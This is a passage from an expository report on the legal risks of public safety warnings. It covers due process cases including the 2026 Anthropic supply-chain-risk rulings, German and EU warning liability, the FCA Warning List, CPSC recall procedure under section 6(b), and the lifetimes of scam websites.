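A public compensation fund would be fairer to growers and could make early warnings easier to defend politically. It would shift the cost of a false alarm from growers to taxpayers without reducing it. If payments came out of the agency's own budget, officials might wait longer before warning.

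### When reputation needs a hearing

An agency that is safe from damages claims can still violate the Constitution. The government may not deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. A warning can damage a reputation, so the question is whether a good reputation counts as liberty or property.

In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that damage to a person's reputation alone does not entitle them to due process. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, had sent about 800 shopkeepers a flyer showing "active shoplifters". It included Edward Davis, who had been arrested but not convicted. A judge dismissed the charge soon afterwards.

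The result is different when the government also removes a right or changes someone's legal status, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in liquor shops naming a woman as an excessive drinker, which under state law made it illegal to sell or give her alcohol. The Court held that she should have had notice and a hearing first.

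### Anthropic v. Department of War

Two courts applied these principles in 2026 to Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a national security supply chain risk under two statutes.

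Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of those statutes and on the orders of 27 February in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of 27 August. She found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. The stigma was clear because Hegseth had publicly labelled the company an adversary of the United States. The "plus" was the loss of its right to compete for federal work and to do business with defence contractors. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, had reached a similar conclusion about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies", which cannot receive certain government contracts.

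Lin then applied the standard test for what process the government owes. Under that test, a judge weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest in acting without them. Similar quantities determine a warning threshold, although judges don't put numbers on them.

The risk of a mistake was high because the department had misunderstood the technology. In the department's four-page justification, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Anthropic could have explained this before the designation, but it learned the basis for the designation only after it sued.

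The government can sometimes act first and hear objections later, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money out of reach. Lin found no such urgency. By then the department was relying on the risk that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws. But the department tests each model and decides when to deploy it, so it had time to hear from Anthropic.

The department raised several objections:

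- It argued that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, since its revenue had grown. Lin replied that the growth came after she had temporarily blocked the measures.
- It pointed out that not every agency had complied with the orders before then. Lin held that what mattered was what the orders told agencies to do.
- It argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. Lin held that this was not enough without a strong reason for skipping the earlier hearing.
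- It noted that the statute let it limit what it disclosed. Lin answered that obeying a statute does not excuse a breach of the Constitution, and that the department had in any case filed its whole record publicly.

Lin set the designation aside. In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors and sent the matter back to the department without cancelling the listing. She went further because she also found that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk and that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

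The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other statute, a 2018 procurement law, and reached the opposite result. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026, two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. The 2018 law normally requires notice and a chance to respond, but lets the department delay them when national security urgently requires action. The majority held that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair opportunity to contest it.

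According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department sent its supporting material on 19 March and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority reasoned that any error in skipping the earlier notice was harmless because Anthropic had already made its case and lost.

The different statutes account for part of the conflict. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", which the D.C. Circuit majority held required no bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, criticises that reading in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for exposing contractors who openly enforce their licence terms. The disagreement about due process is harder to attribute to the statutes, because neither court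 could identify a hearing before the designation. The judges differed mainly over how urgent the matter was and whether a later hearing could make up for the missing one.

Only one of the two designations now stands, and both rulings could still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing among other things that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order of March (Anthropic, *Brief of Petitioner*, 2026).

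### How a designation differs from a warning

A safety warning gives people information and leaves the decision to them. The designation of Anthropic took that decision away from military contractors, even those that didn't share the department's concerns. If the department had only published its view that Claude's restrictions might disrupt operations, Anthropic would probably have had no due process claim under *Paul v. Davis*. It might still have alleged retaliation, since officials can use a warning to punish a critic.

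A publication's name doesn't determine which kind it is. Suppose an AI oversight body publishes a warning about a model, and procurement rules automatically bar agencies from buying any model with such a warning. The developer would lose a right as well as some of its reputation, and could demand a hearing. The body can avoid this by deciding on exclusion separately, after hearing from the company, so that it can still warn the public quickly.

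Courts may also judge urgency differently in the two cases. Consumers can lose money or fall ill while an authority waits to hear from a company, which is a specific reason to warn them before the company responds. On Lin's findings, the department had no comparable reason, because it controlled when to deploy new models.

### Germany and the European Union

German authorities have more reason to fear paying damages. Under the civil code and the constitution, the state is liable when an official negligently breaches a duty owed to someone and causes them a loss. In 1985 the regional administration in Stuttgart warned the public about pasta made by Birkel, a well-known manufacturer, saying it contained spoiled egg. The city's higher regional court held in 1990 that the warning was unlawful, and the state of Baden-Württemberg later paid Birkel about 12.8 million marks in a settlement.

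Germany's Constitutional Court gave authorities more freedom to publish in 2002, in a case about a government list of wines containing diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze. It held that the state may publish accurate and objective information that matters to consumers. An authority may publish before it has established all the facts if it has investigated as carefully as the circumstances allow and the public interest justifies publication, but the court said it should then normally tell people what remains uncertain. Calibrated hedges therefore have a legal value in Germany that the FDA's hedges did not have in the tomato case.

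The 2011 *E. coli* outbreak in Germany, which killed more than 50 people, led to another mistaken warning. On 26 May, Hamburg's health minister announced that laboratory staff had found the bacteria on cucumbers from Spain. Sales of Spanish vegetables collapsed. Within days, further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a dangerous type of *E. coli*, but not the strain behind the outbreak. Investigators eventually traced that strain to sprouts grown in northern Germany from imported fenugreek seeds.

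Frunet, one of the Spanish companies that Hamburg had identified, sued the city. In 2015 Hamburg's regional court, ruling at first instance, held the city liable in principle but did not set the amount of damages. The European Union had meanwhile paid vegetable growers more than €200 million in emergency aid, without requiring them to prove that any authority was at fault. American tomato growers would have needed Congress to provide similar aid.

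Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, was less successful. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, advised people to replace Kaspersky's software. It warned that a Russian software maker could carry out attacks itself, or that the Russian state could force it to take part or exploit it without its knowledge. The BSI did not accuse Kaspersky of an attack. Kaspersky called the warning political and asked the courts for an urgent order against it.

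The administrative court in Cologne refused Kaspersky urgent relief against the warning on 1 April, and the higher administrative court in Münster upheld the refusal on 28 April. German law allowed the BSI to warn when there were sufficient indications of a danger, and the judges found these in the software's deep access to users' computers and in Russia's conduct. In June the Constitutional Court declined to take up Kaspersky's complaint because the company had not first pursued a full case in the lower courts. The rulings on urgent relief did not finally decide whether the warning was lawful.

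These cases differ partly in how much each authority claimed. Officials in Stuttgart said that Birkel's pasta was spoiled and could not support that claim in court. The BSI said only that the software posed a risk in the circumstances, and gave its reasons. The BSI's success suggests that German authorities can name a company on incomplete evidence if they have a clear legal power and do not overstate what they know.

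EU food law also lets member states allow authorities to name companies. In *Berger v Freistaat Bayern* (2013), Bavarian authorities had told the public that game meat from a named company was unfit to eat, although they had not shown that it was a danger to health. EU law requires authorities to inform the public when they reasonably suspect a health risk, and the company sought damages, arguing that they could not name it without such a suspicion. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that national law may allow authorities to name the company when food is unfit to eat, as long as they respect the rules on professional secrecy.

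Companies can also sue the EU's own institutions for damages, but they must prove a sufficiently serious breach of EU law. This test would apply to warnings from the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models.

### The FCA's immunity and its limits

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 protects the FCA and its staff from damages claims over anything they do in carrying out its functions, except for acts in bad faith and breaches of human rights law. A firm wrongly included on the Warning List could therefore rarely recover its losses, so fear of libel damages cannot fully explain the "may be" on the FCA's standard page.

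The FCA faces tighter limits on what it may disclose. Under the Act, staff who disclose confidential information received from firms commit a crime unless they have consent or a legal exception applies. The Act also restricts what the FCA can publish about proposed enforcement action. Under its own policy, the FCA normally announces an investigation into an authorised firm only in exceptional circumstances. In 2024 it proposed naming such firms whenever that was in the public interest, but dropped the idea in March 2025 after strong opposition from industry and politicians.

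A firm can ask a court to review the FCA's decision even when it cannot claim damages. In 2025 a firm known in the proceedings as CIT challenged the FCA's plan to name it as under investigation. The High Court dismissed the claim, accepting that the FCA had been entitled to find the circumstances exceptional. The policy therefore does allow early naming, but such a challenge can delay an announcement while people continue to lose money.

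Newspapers that report the FCA's warnings do not share its immunity, but they have qualified privilege for a fair and accurate summary of an official notice. A reporter who changes "may be providing" to "is providing" might lose that protection, so the hedged wording can matter more to the press than to the regulator. A new British AI oversight body would get immunity like the FCA's only if Parliament granted it. A unit inside an ordinary government department would have to rely on truth, privilege and the other general defences.

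### Evaluators outside government

Universities, charities and private testing companies generally have none of these immunities. This matters for AI because outside researchers may find a dangerous flaw in a model before any authority does. Working under contract to a federal agency does not necessarily protect them, since the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency.

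US law still protects careful evaluators well. In 1970 the magazine *Consumer Reports* reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of instruments tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued. The trial judge found the statement false, because the sound moved along the wall between the speakers. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher in 1984, because Bose, which counted as a public figure, had not proved that the reviewer knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. But a less prominent company might only have to prove carelessness. The ruling also came 14 years after the review, and few AI safety charities could afford such a case.

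In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires a company suing for defamation to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss. Researchers can defend themselves by proving that the statement was true or that they reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The Act also gives qualified privilege to properly peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals, but peer review is usually too slow for an urgent warning.

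Contracts create a separate risk. An evaluator that tests a model under a confidentiality agreement may face a claim for publishing the results even if they are true, and hedging them is no defence. The evaluator can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that it may report dangers to an authority. In many legal systems, an honest report to a body with a duty to act on it has at least qualified privilege. The authority can then check the findings and publish a warning under its own legal protection.

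| Who issues the warning | Who a company can sue, and for what | What remains risky |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | The United States for negligence, but usually without success; the agency for breach of the Constitution or of a statute | Removing a right without a hearing; retaliating against a critic; breaking a mandatory rule; years of litigation |
| US state or local body | The body or its officials, depending on state law; constitutional claims also apply | Assuming that federal immunity applies |
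| German authority | The state or city for damages; the authority for an order to stop | Stating a suspicion as fact; investigating carelessly; naming a company without a clear legal power |
| EU institution | The EU for damages, after a sufficiently serious breach of law | Disclosing trade secrets; exceeding the institution's powers |
| FCA | The FCA for damages only for bad faith or breach of human rights; otherwise by judicial review | Disclosing confidential information; departing from its own publicity policy; delay |
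| UK government department | The department for defamation or by judicial review | Being unable to prove the statement or show that a defence applies |
| Evaluator or researcher outside government | The individual or organisation for defamation or breach of contract | Legal costs, even after winning; confidentiality terms; claims that go beyond the evidence |

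## Hearing the company before publishing: product recalls

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees about 15,000 types of product, from cribs to treadmills. Section 6(b) of the *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) usually requires it to tell a manufacturer what it plans to publish and wait for a reply before identifying the company in a warning. Critics blame this requirement for infant deaths, while its defenders consider it basic fairness.

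### How section 6(b) works

The procedure applies when an ordinary reader could easily identify the manufacturer from the information, so it normally doesn't cover a warning about inclined sleepers in general. It binds individual commissioners and staff as well as the agency.

1. Notice: the CPSC sends the manufacturer a summary at least 15 days before publication. Until 2008 the period was 30 days.
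2. Comments: the manufacturer can dispute the information, and can insist that the CPSC publish its comments or a summary of them alongside.
3. Checks: the CPSC must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, and that releasing it is fair and serves the purposes of the Act.
4. Second notice: if the manufacturer calls the information inaccurate and the CPSC disagrees, the agency must give at least five more days' notice.
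5. Court: the manufacturer can ask a federal judge to block publication, and the judge may do so if the CPSC has not taken those reasonable steps. If the CPSC asks for a quick decision, the judge must rule within 30 days.

A disputed warning therefore takes at least 20 days, and about 50 if the company sues and the judge uses all the time allowed. The CPSC can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it. It can skip the procedure if it has reasonable cause to believe that a product breaks a safety rule. That exemption seems to cover a recent warning about Mommy & Me playpen mattresses, which the CPSC says violate the mandatory standard for crib mattresses.

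Stricter limits apply to what a company itself reports about a possible defect. The CPSC generally cannot release that information unless the company agrees to publication or a settlement, or the agency files a formal complaint, suspects a breach of a safety rule, or makes the public health finding.

If the CPSC finds that it has published inaccurate or misleading information, it must retract that information in an equivalent manner. The CPSC is also easier to sue than the FDA was over its tomato warning. Congress allows damages claims for misrepresentation or grossly negligent use of discretion by the CPSC or its staff, unless the claim concerns a formal agency action such as an order.

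### The Rock 'n Play sleeper

In 2009, Fisher-Price introduced the Rock 'n Play, a padded cradle that held a baby at an angle. In *Delay and Secrecy*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Gregg (2019) uses the cradle to argue for repealing section 6(b).

- 31 May 2018: The CPSC issues an alert about "inclined sleep products". It says it is aware of infant deaths and urges caregivers to use the restraints, but names no brand.
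- Early 2019: CPSC staff answer a data request from the magazine *Consumer Reports* and accidentally leave in details that identify products. The data link at least 19 deaths to the Rock 'n Play.
- 5 April 2019: With the magazine about to publish, the CPSC and Fisher-Price name the product. They report ten deaths since 2015 and tell parents to stop using it once a baby is three months old or can roll over.
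- 8 April 2019: *Consumer Reports* publishes its investigation, which counts at least 32 deaths, including some of babies younger than three months.
- 12 April 2019: Fisher-Price recalls all 4.7 million sleepers.

The 2018 alert didn't tell parents what they most needed to know, which was whether they owned one of these products. "Inclined sleeper" is an industry term, and Gregg compares using it to warning people about a "smooth, peanut-based spread". The advice was also weak, because telling parents to fasten the restraints implied that the sleeper was then safe. Within a week of the magazine's article, the advice had changed from using the product carefully to not using it at all.

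The CPSC issued the named alert 309 days after the general one. Had it notified Fisher-Price on the day of the general alert, the 15-day and five-day periods could have ended by 20 June 2018, so the statutory wait explains little of the delay. Officials may have wanted more evidence, feared a lawsuit or felt bound by the limits on company reports. Gregg describes vague alerts as the agency's usual way around section 6(b). If that is right, the law did more harm by encouraging vagueness than by imposing a 15-day wait.

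General warnings can still be useful. The CPSC had urged parents since 2009 to secure furniture that might tip over, and IKEA didn't recall its Malm dressers until 2016. That advice also protected owners of other companies' dressers, as Gregg accepts. But parents who hadn't anchored their furniture couldn't have known that the CPSC was particularly worried about the model in their child's bedroom.

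### The Peloton Tread+

The Tread+ was a home treadmill that could pull children, pets and objects under its rear. The CPSC warned the public about it without the manufacturer's agreement.

- December 2018: Peloton begins to receive reports of the problem.
- 4 March 2021: Peloton reports it to the CPSC. By then the company has more than 150 reports, including the death of a child and 13 injuries.
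- 17 April 2021: The CPSC finds that public health and safety requires a quick warning, and tells households with children to stop using the treadmill. It cites 39 incidents. Peloton calls the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and says people can keep using the machine if they follow the safety instructions.
- 5 May 2021: Peloton recalls about 125,000 treadmills. Its chief executive, John Foley, says the company was wrong to resist.
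- 28 December 2022: The CPSC provisionally accepts a settlement in which Peloton will pay $19,065,000.

According to National Law Review's *Peloton Pays CPSC $19 Million for Failure to Report*, Peloton agreed to pay $16,025,000 for reporting late and the rest of the $19 million for distributing treadmills it had already recalled. Peloton denied wrongdoing. Companies normally have 24 hours to report a dangerous defect, or up to ten days if they are unsure whether they need to report it.

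Peloton held reports for about 27 months before it told the CPSC, which then took 44 days to warn the public. Repealing section 6(b) could have shortened only the 44 days. For 18 days after the warning, Peloton told owners they did not need to follow the CPSC's advice to stop using the product. Some owners probably believed Peloton, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Is section 6(b) a gag rule?

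CPSC commissioner Elliot Kaye told Congress in 2019 that "people die because of Section 6(b)." Gregg argues that the law gives companies "a virtual veto" that other federal health and safety regulators don't face. The road safety agency, for example, could call publicly for the recall of millions of Takata airbags. The procedure is also laborious. In 2014 the CPSC sent manufacturers 6,639 notices, nearly all by post, and overruled their claims of inaccuracy in 203 cases. But most of those notices resulted from requests for records, so the figures are weak evidence of how long urgent warnings take.

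Courts have usually sided with the CPSC when companies tried to block publication. In 1982 the toy maker Danara tried to stop a press release saying that four of its squeeze toys could choke babies. The judge refused to block it because the information was accurate and might save an infant's life. Gregg concludes that companies use section 6(b) to gain time rather than to correct errors. The cases only weakly support this, because a company that persuades the agency to fix a mistake has no reason to sue.

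Peter Feldman, a Republican commissioner, rejected the whole complaint in August 2023. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman*, Feldman (2023) argues that the CPSC does not need a company's permission and can publish in as little as 24 hours if it makes the public health finding. By his count, it had issued a record 25 warnings without the company's agreement in the previous two years, compared with few if any from 2013 to 2016. He attributes the earlier shortage to a lack of will at the agency, which Kaye chaired for much of that period.

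Feldman is right about the law. Congress had not changed the notice procedure between the years with few warnings and the years with many, so officials already had a power they were not using. But if officials fear blame for false alarms more than for silence, a power they must choose to use over a company's objections is weak protection. The years from 2013 to 2016 show how weak it can be, even without a gag rule.

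### Why companies want a hearing

Weighted sleep sacks and swaddles press lightly on a baby's chest. Dreamland Baby, which has sold more than a million weighted sleep products, compares the pressure to that of a slice of cheese. In June 2022 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents against such products. It knew of one trial, in which 16 infants lay under a one-pound blanket for 30 minutes without ill effects, but no study had shown that weights were safe for unsupervised sleep. The CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) then issued similar advice.

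On 8 November 2023 the CPSC's commissioners voted 3–1 against starting work on a mandatory standard, and the chairman said staff had not done the necessary research. Richard Trumka, the commissioner who had proposed it, publicly criticised the products the same day and later urged retailers to stop selling them. The CPSC also added "Don't use weighted blankets or weighted swaddles" to its website, supported only by two links to the CDC and NIH.

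Dreamland had no chance to respond before any of this. The notice rule did not apply because the website did not name the company. However, NCLA's *Request by Dreamland Baby Co. for Retraction of Information* (2024) says that Dreamland and one competitor dominate the market. NCLA is a civil liberties group that represents Dreamland. Trumka's letters to retailers linked to searches that brought up Dreamland's products, but a judge later held that this was not a clear enough violation to sustain a claim.

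Dreamland's competitor Nested Bean lost its retailers and laid off more than 90% of its staff, according to its lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation. NCLA (2026) says the warning nearly put Dreamland out of business. Both accounts come from the companies' side, but it is plausible that shops would drop a baby product after a safety commissioner's letter.

The evidence of harm was weak. CPSC data covering 2011 to April 2024 included five deaths and eight injuries involving weighted sleep products, and outside reviewers found no pattern in them. More than 3,000 babies die suddenly and unexpectedly in the US each year. Companies sold over 3.5 million weighted sleep products in a decade, so some babies would have died while wearing one even if the weight did no harm. But the CPSC does not learn of every death, and a dangerous product might not produce a clear pattern in 13 cases.

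Advising parents to avoid the products could still have been right, because an ordinary sleep sack costs little and a mistake could kill a baby. A hearing would have let Dreamland challenge the figures and made the CPSC decide what its advice was based on. The agency could then have told parents that nobody had shown these products to be safe, which is more accurate than calling them dangerous.

In August 2024 the CPSC refused to retract the website advice, voting 3–0 with two abstentions. Feldman and Dziak (2024), who abstained, objected in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak on the Retraction* that Dreamland had sent one letter and staff had drafted one reply, and that neither side had a chance to rebut the other. Dreamland sued that November.

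In *Dreamland Baby Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed all but one of Dreamland's claims. He accepted that the CPSC had some evidence of risk and the power to publish advice. But he could not tell whether officials had relied on that evidence or had simply copied other agencies, and he wrote that consensus from "a data-less echo chamber" would seem arbitrary. In 2026 a judge sent the matter back to the agency because it had not adequately explained either the warning or its refusal to retract it, according to Law360's *CPSC Told To Explain Warning Against Weighted Baby Blankets*. Konnath (2025) reports in *Baby Co. Says CPSC's 'False' Safety Concerns Tanked Sales* that Dreamland has filed a separate $90 million suit over Trumka's statements.

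Section 6(b) worked badly for both sides in these disputes because it applies only when a warning makes the manufacturer identifiable. The CPSC could avoid the procedure by keeping its warnings general. As a result, Rock 'n Play owners didn't get the information they needed, and Dreamland didn't get the hearing that being named would have given it.

### A changed agency and an unchanged law

Congress had not amended section 6(b) as of November 2025, but the agency that applies it has changed a great deal. President Trump removed the three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and Douglas Dziak resigned that August, leaving Feldman as the only commissioner. Before Dziak left, he and Feldman voted to delegate nearly all of the commission's powers to the chairman. No court had ruled on that delegation when Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls, and Recent Enforcement Actions* described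 it. Two new members restored the quorum in 2026, the second taking office on 8 September, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

The smaller commission did not issue fewer warnings. The combined number of recalls and warnings issued without company agreement was 28% higher in January to August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, the agency's executive director said at a hearing summarised in Arnold & Porter's *CPSC a Commission of One and Priorities for the Year Ahead* (2025). In January 2026 the CPSC again cited a record number of such warnings as proof that no gag rule exists. The increase supports Feldman's reading of the law, though the number of warnings does not show how many people they protected.

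In June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had protected members of independent commissions from dismissal at will. A president who dislikes a warning now has more power over the people who issue it. A published procedure is therefore more valuable to companies and consumers, because it leaves less to the judgement of whoever is in office.

Compulsory recalls remain slow. The CPSC warned parents about the Podster, an infant lounger made by Leachco, in January 2022 and soon began proceedings to force a recall. An administrative judge ruled for the company in 2024. On 16 March 2026, four years after the warning, the agency set aside that ruling and dropped its case (Arnold & Porter, *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism*, 2026). An agency that waited to win such a case before warning parents could leave them uninformed for most of a child's early life.

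### Do people respond to recall notices?

At a workshop in July 2017, CPSC staff reported that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, by refunding, replacing, repairing or destroying them. Most of those products were still in warehouses and shops. Among products already in people's homes, the rate was about 6%. When companies could contact buyers directly, it was about 50%.

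The 6% figure understates how many people protect themselves, because some throw a cheap product away without telling anyone and others stopped using it years ago. The comparison with 50% is also confounded, because companies are more likely to have contact details for people who bought expensive products, and those owners have more reason to claim a refund. Still, such a large gap suggests that many owners never hear about a recall or never connect it with something they own.

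The Rock 'n Play recall shows what can happen when a clear message does not reach everyone. When the CPSC and Fisher-Price repeated the recall announcement in January 2023, they had reports of about 100 deaths, at least eight of them after the original recall.

Recall wording can also discourage action, much as legal hedges do. Companies often describe a recall as "voluntary", which in the US usually means only that they agreed to it without a formal order. Readers could easily think that returning the product is optional. Companies also say they are acting "out of an abundance of caution", which suggests that the danger is remote, even when people have been hurt. When Fisher-Price announced its recall, it said, "We stand by the safety of our products".

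No published trial appears to have compared return rates with and without these phrases. In a 1994 experiment on company responses to faulty products, George Siomkos and Gary Kurzbard found that people perceived less danger when the company recalled the product voluntarily. That perception helps the company's reputation, but it could make owners less likely to act. Until someone tests the phrases on real notices, regulators have good reason to keep them out of the headline and the instructions, since owners don't need them to understand what to do.

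For an ordinary recall, collecting customers' contact details may save more people than abolishing a 15-day notice. Suppose a product causes harm at a steady rate for 200 days. Warning owners on day two instead of day 20 leaves 198 days of harm to prevent rather than 180, an improvement of 10%. Raising the share of owners who act from 6% to 50% would prevent more than eight times as much harm. But if the warning took 309 days to name the product, as in the Rock 'n Play case, the delay would matter more, because the 200 days of harm would already be over.

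### A short, fixed time to reply

A company can often spot a mistake in a warning quickly because it knows which model has which part, whether a product is counterfeit and whether a phone number is its own. FTX disputed the last of these points after the FCA's warning. A reply period is worthwhile if it catches enough such mistakes to justify the harm that occurs during the wait.

Let p again be the probability that the danger is real and C the cost of a false alarm. Let r be the share of false alarms that the company's reply would expose, and h the harm that a warning would prevent each day. Waiting t days for the reply is worthwhile when

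(1 − p) × r × C > p × h × t

Suppose p is 80%, a false alarm would cost $1 million and a reply would expose half of all false alarms. The reply is worth $100,000 on average. If a correct warning would prevent $10,000 of harm a day, it is worth waiting up to 12.5 days for the reply. At $100,000 a day, the limit falls to 30 hours. A single period for every product is therefore hard to justify. One or two days would suit a risk of death or serious injury, and the existing 15 days might suit a slow or minor hazard.

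The authority should set the deadline when it sends the draft, and publish when the deadline passes unless the company has shown that a material fact is wrong or a court has ordered a delay. It should print the company's reply next to the warning, or state that the company did not answer. Under section 6(b), officials must make a special finding to publish early. If publication were the default, they would have to justify each extension by naming the fact they still need to check and setting a new date.

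A small company may struggle to assemble test results in two days, but it can still point out an obvious error, and the authority can keep checking after it issues the warning. The authority should also consult the main manufacturers before it issues a general warning about a product that only two or three companies make. That would have given Dreamland a hearing, and it would remove the authority's incentive to leave out a brand name that parents need.

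## Naming a firm or describing a method: scam alerts

Unlike the Rock 'n Play, which was sold under one name for ten years, a fraudulent website can change its name within a day. Authorities that warn about scams therefore choose between naming a firm or website and describing a method, such as cloning a relative's voice to ask for money.

An alert that names a firm is easy to follow, but it makes an accusation and covers only that name. An alert that describes a method needs little legal checking because it accuses nobody, and it also covers fraudsters whom no authority has detected. But readers have to recognise the method while a fraudster is using it on them.

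### How a firm gets onto the Warning List

The FCA's Warning List had grown to 19,183 entries by 2026. In reply to an information request, the FCA (2026) counted 2,329 alerts in 2025, or about nine every working day. Of these, 1,528 concerned unauthorised crypto businesses and promotions.

Some entries come from public reports and others from the FCA's own searches. By 2022 its software was scanning 100,000 websites a day, according to Credit Connect's *FCA data strategy helping fraud crackdown* (2022). The FCA asks web hosts to shut down fraudulent sites but cannot force them to, so an alert may be the strongest step it can take quickly.

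Few of the FCA's warnings can have followed a formal investigation. The FCA opened 16 investigations into unauthorised firms in 2020/21 (FCA, 2024) but issued about 1,200 warnings in 2020. Staff seem to rely mostly on what they can see from outside, such as the register, the firm's website and social media accounts, and whether the firm answers a letter. The "may be" on the FCA's standard page is therefore probably often an honest description of what they know.

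The FCA says it adds firms "as soon as possible" but gives no figure. It used to worry that an early warning would make evidence and money disappear. Mark Steward, then its head of enforcement, argued in 2021 that online scams had changed this reasoning, because investigators can see a public advertisement at the same time as its victims. International Adviser quotes him as hoping to catch suspicious advertisements within 24 hours of their appearance. He told members of Parliament the same year that the FCA was already issuing warnings within 24 hours.

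A complaint about a website reported in 2020 describes a much longer wait. The complainant, who had sent the FCA more than 900 scam reports in two years, reported the site and its Google advertisement on 28 May. The FCA asked for more information the next day but did not publish a warning until 22 December, 208 days after the report. The complainant said it did so only because a journalist had asked why there was no warning.

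Nobody has ruled on whether that delay was justified. The Complaints Commissioner (2022), who independently reviews complaints about the FCA, rejected the complaint about it because it came too late and the complainant had not been directly affected. A victim who lost money could have complained, but would first have had to learn that someone else had reported the site months earlier. A firm on the list knows what to complain about, which is one more reason officials hear more about false alarms than about missed warnings.

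### The insolvency practitioner's complaint

In December 2023, FCA staff began to suspect that a small company was linked to another firm they were worried about. Their evidence came from the other firm's app and website and from the company's own site and social media accounts. The company's sole director was a licensed insolvency practitioner, who deals with businesses that cannot pay their debts. By the FCA's account, staff posted one letter to the company's registered address on 18 December, asking about the connection and giving it until 4 January to respond. They received no reply and put the company on the Warning List on 8 January 2024.

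The practitioner heard about the listing from other people in April and complained, saying that the letter had never arrived and that there was no professional relationship with the other firm. The FCA removed the entry on 23 April, after 106 days, for reasons separate from the complaint. The published documents do not show whether the suspected link existed, so the listing was contested but not proven to be a mistake.

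The practitioner argued that the Christmas holidays left only two business days to answer. That looks too low, because even a letter that arrived on 21 December would have left seven. A better objection is that the FCA treated silence as if the company had read the letter and chosen not to answer. The FCA replied that it had found no telephone number or email address, and did not need to write again because the letter had already explained the likely consequences.

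The Complaints Commissioner (2024) accepted that the FCA should not wait indefinitely while consumers may be losing money. But the public company record gave the director's name and occupation, so staff could have used signed-for post or contacted the professional body. They had searched that body's website, found the same first name and surname beside a different company, and assumed it was someone else. The Commissioner's main criticism was that staff did not write to the company after the listing, when doing so would not have delayed the warning.

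In its response that October, the FCA (2024) refused to apologise but agreed to consider how it deals with unresponsive firms after publishing an alert.

Even with a short, fixed deadline to reply and publication as the default, the FCA would still have listed the company. The company lacked a notice on the day of publication, one of the cheapest safeguards against false alarms. If a second letter had reached the practitioner in January and the FCA had removed the entry within two weeks, the company would have spent 14 days under suspicion instead of 106.

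### When names change faster than the list

Suppose a fraudster uses a name for T days and finds victims at a steady rate, and the authority lists the name after D days. The share of victims who encounter the name after it is listed is 1 − D/T, or zero if D is longer than T. The table applies this formula to the FCA's 24-hour aim, the 21 days between the letter and the listing in the practitioner's case, and the 208 days in the 2020 complaint.

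| How long the fraudster uses the name | Listed after 24 hours | Listed after 21 days | Listed after 208 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 118 days | 99% | 82% | 0% |
| 1 year | over 99% | 94% | 43% |

These are upper limits, because many victims never search the list.

How long names last depends on the type of fraud. Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or another service to steal passwords, can be gone within an hour. *INFERMAL* (2025) reports that a sample of such sites stayed online for an average of 61 minutes, and all for less than 18 hours, so a warning 24 hours after they appeared would have missed them all. The researchers reported 768 other phishing sites to the companies that had registered their addresses. Those sites went offline no sooner, after an average of 70 minutes, perhaps because the companies already knew of them from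 other sources.

Other scams keep their names much longer. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) gives a median lifetime of 118 days for 5,854 web addresses in scam text messages. *Investigating the concentration of High Yield Investment Programs in the United Kingdom* (2022) found that most websites promising implausibly high returns survived for more than a year. Those data end in 2021, before fraudsters could easily generate a convincing replacement with AI. An address can also outlast its use in fraud.

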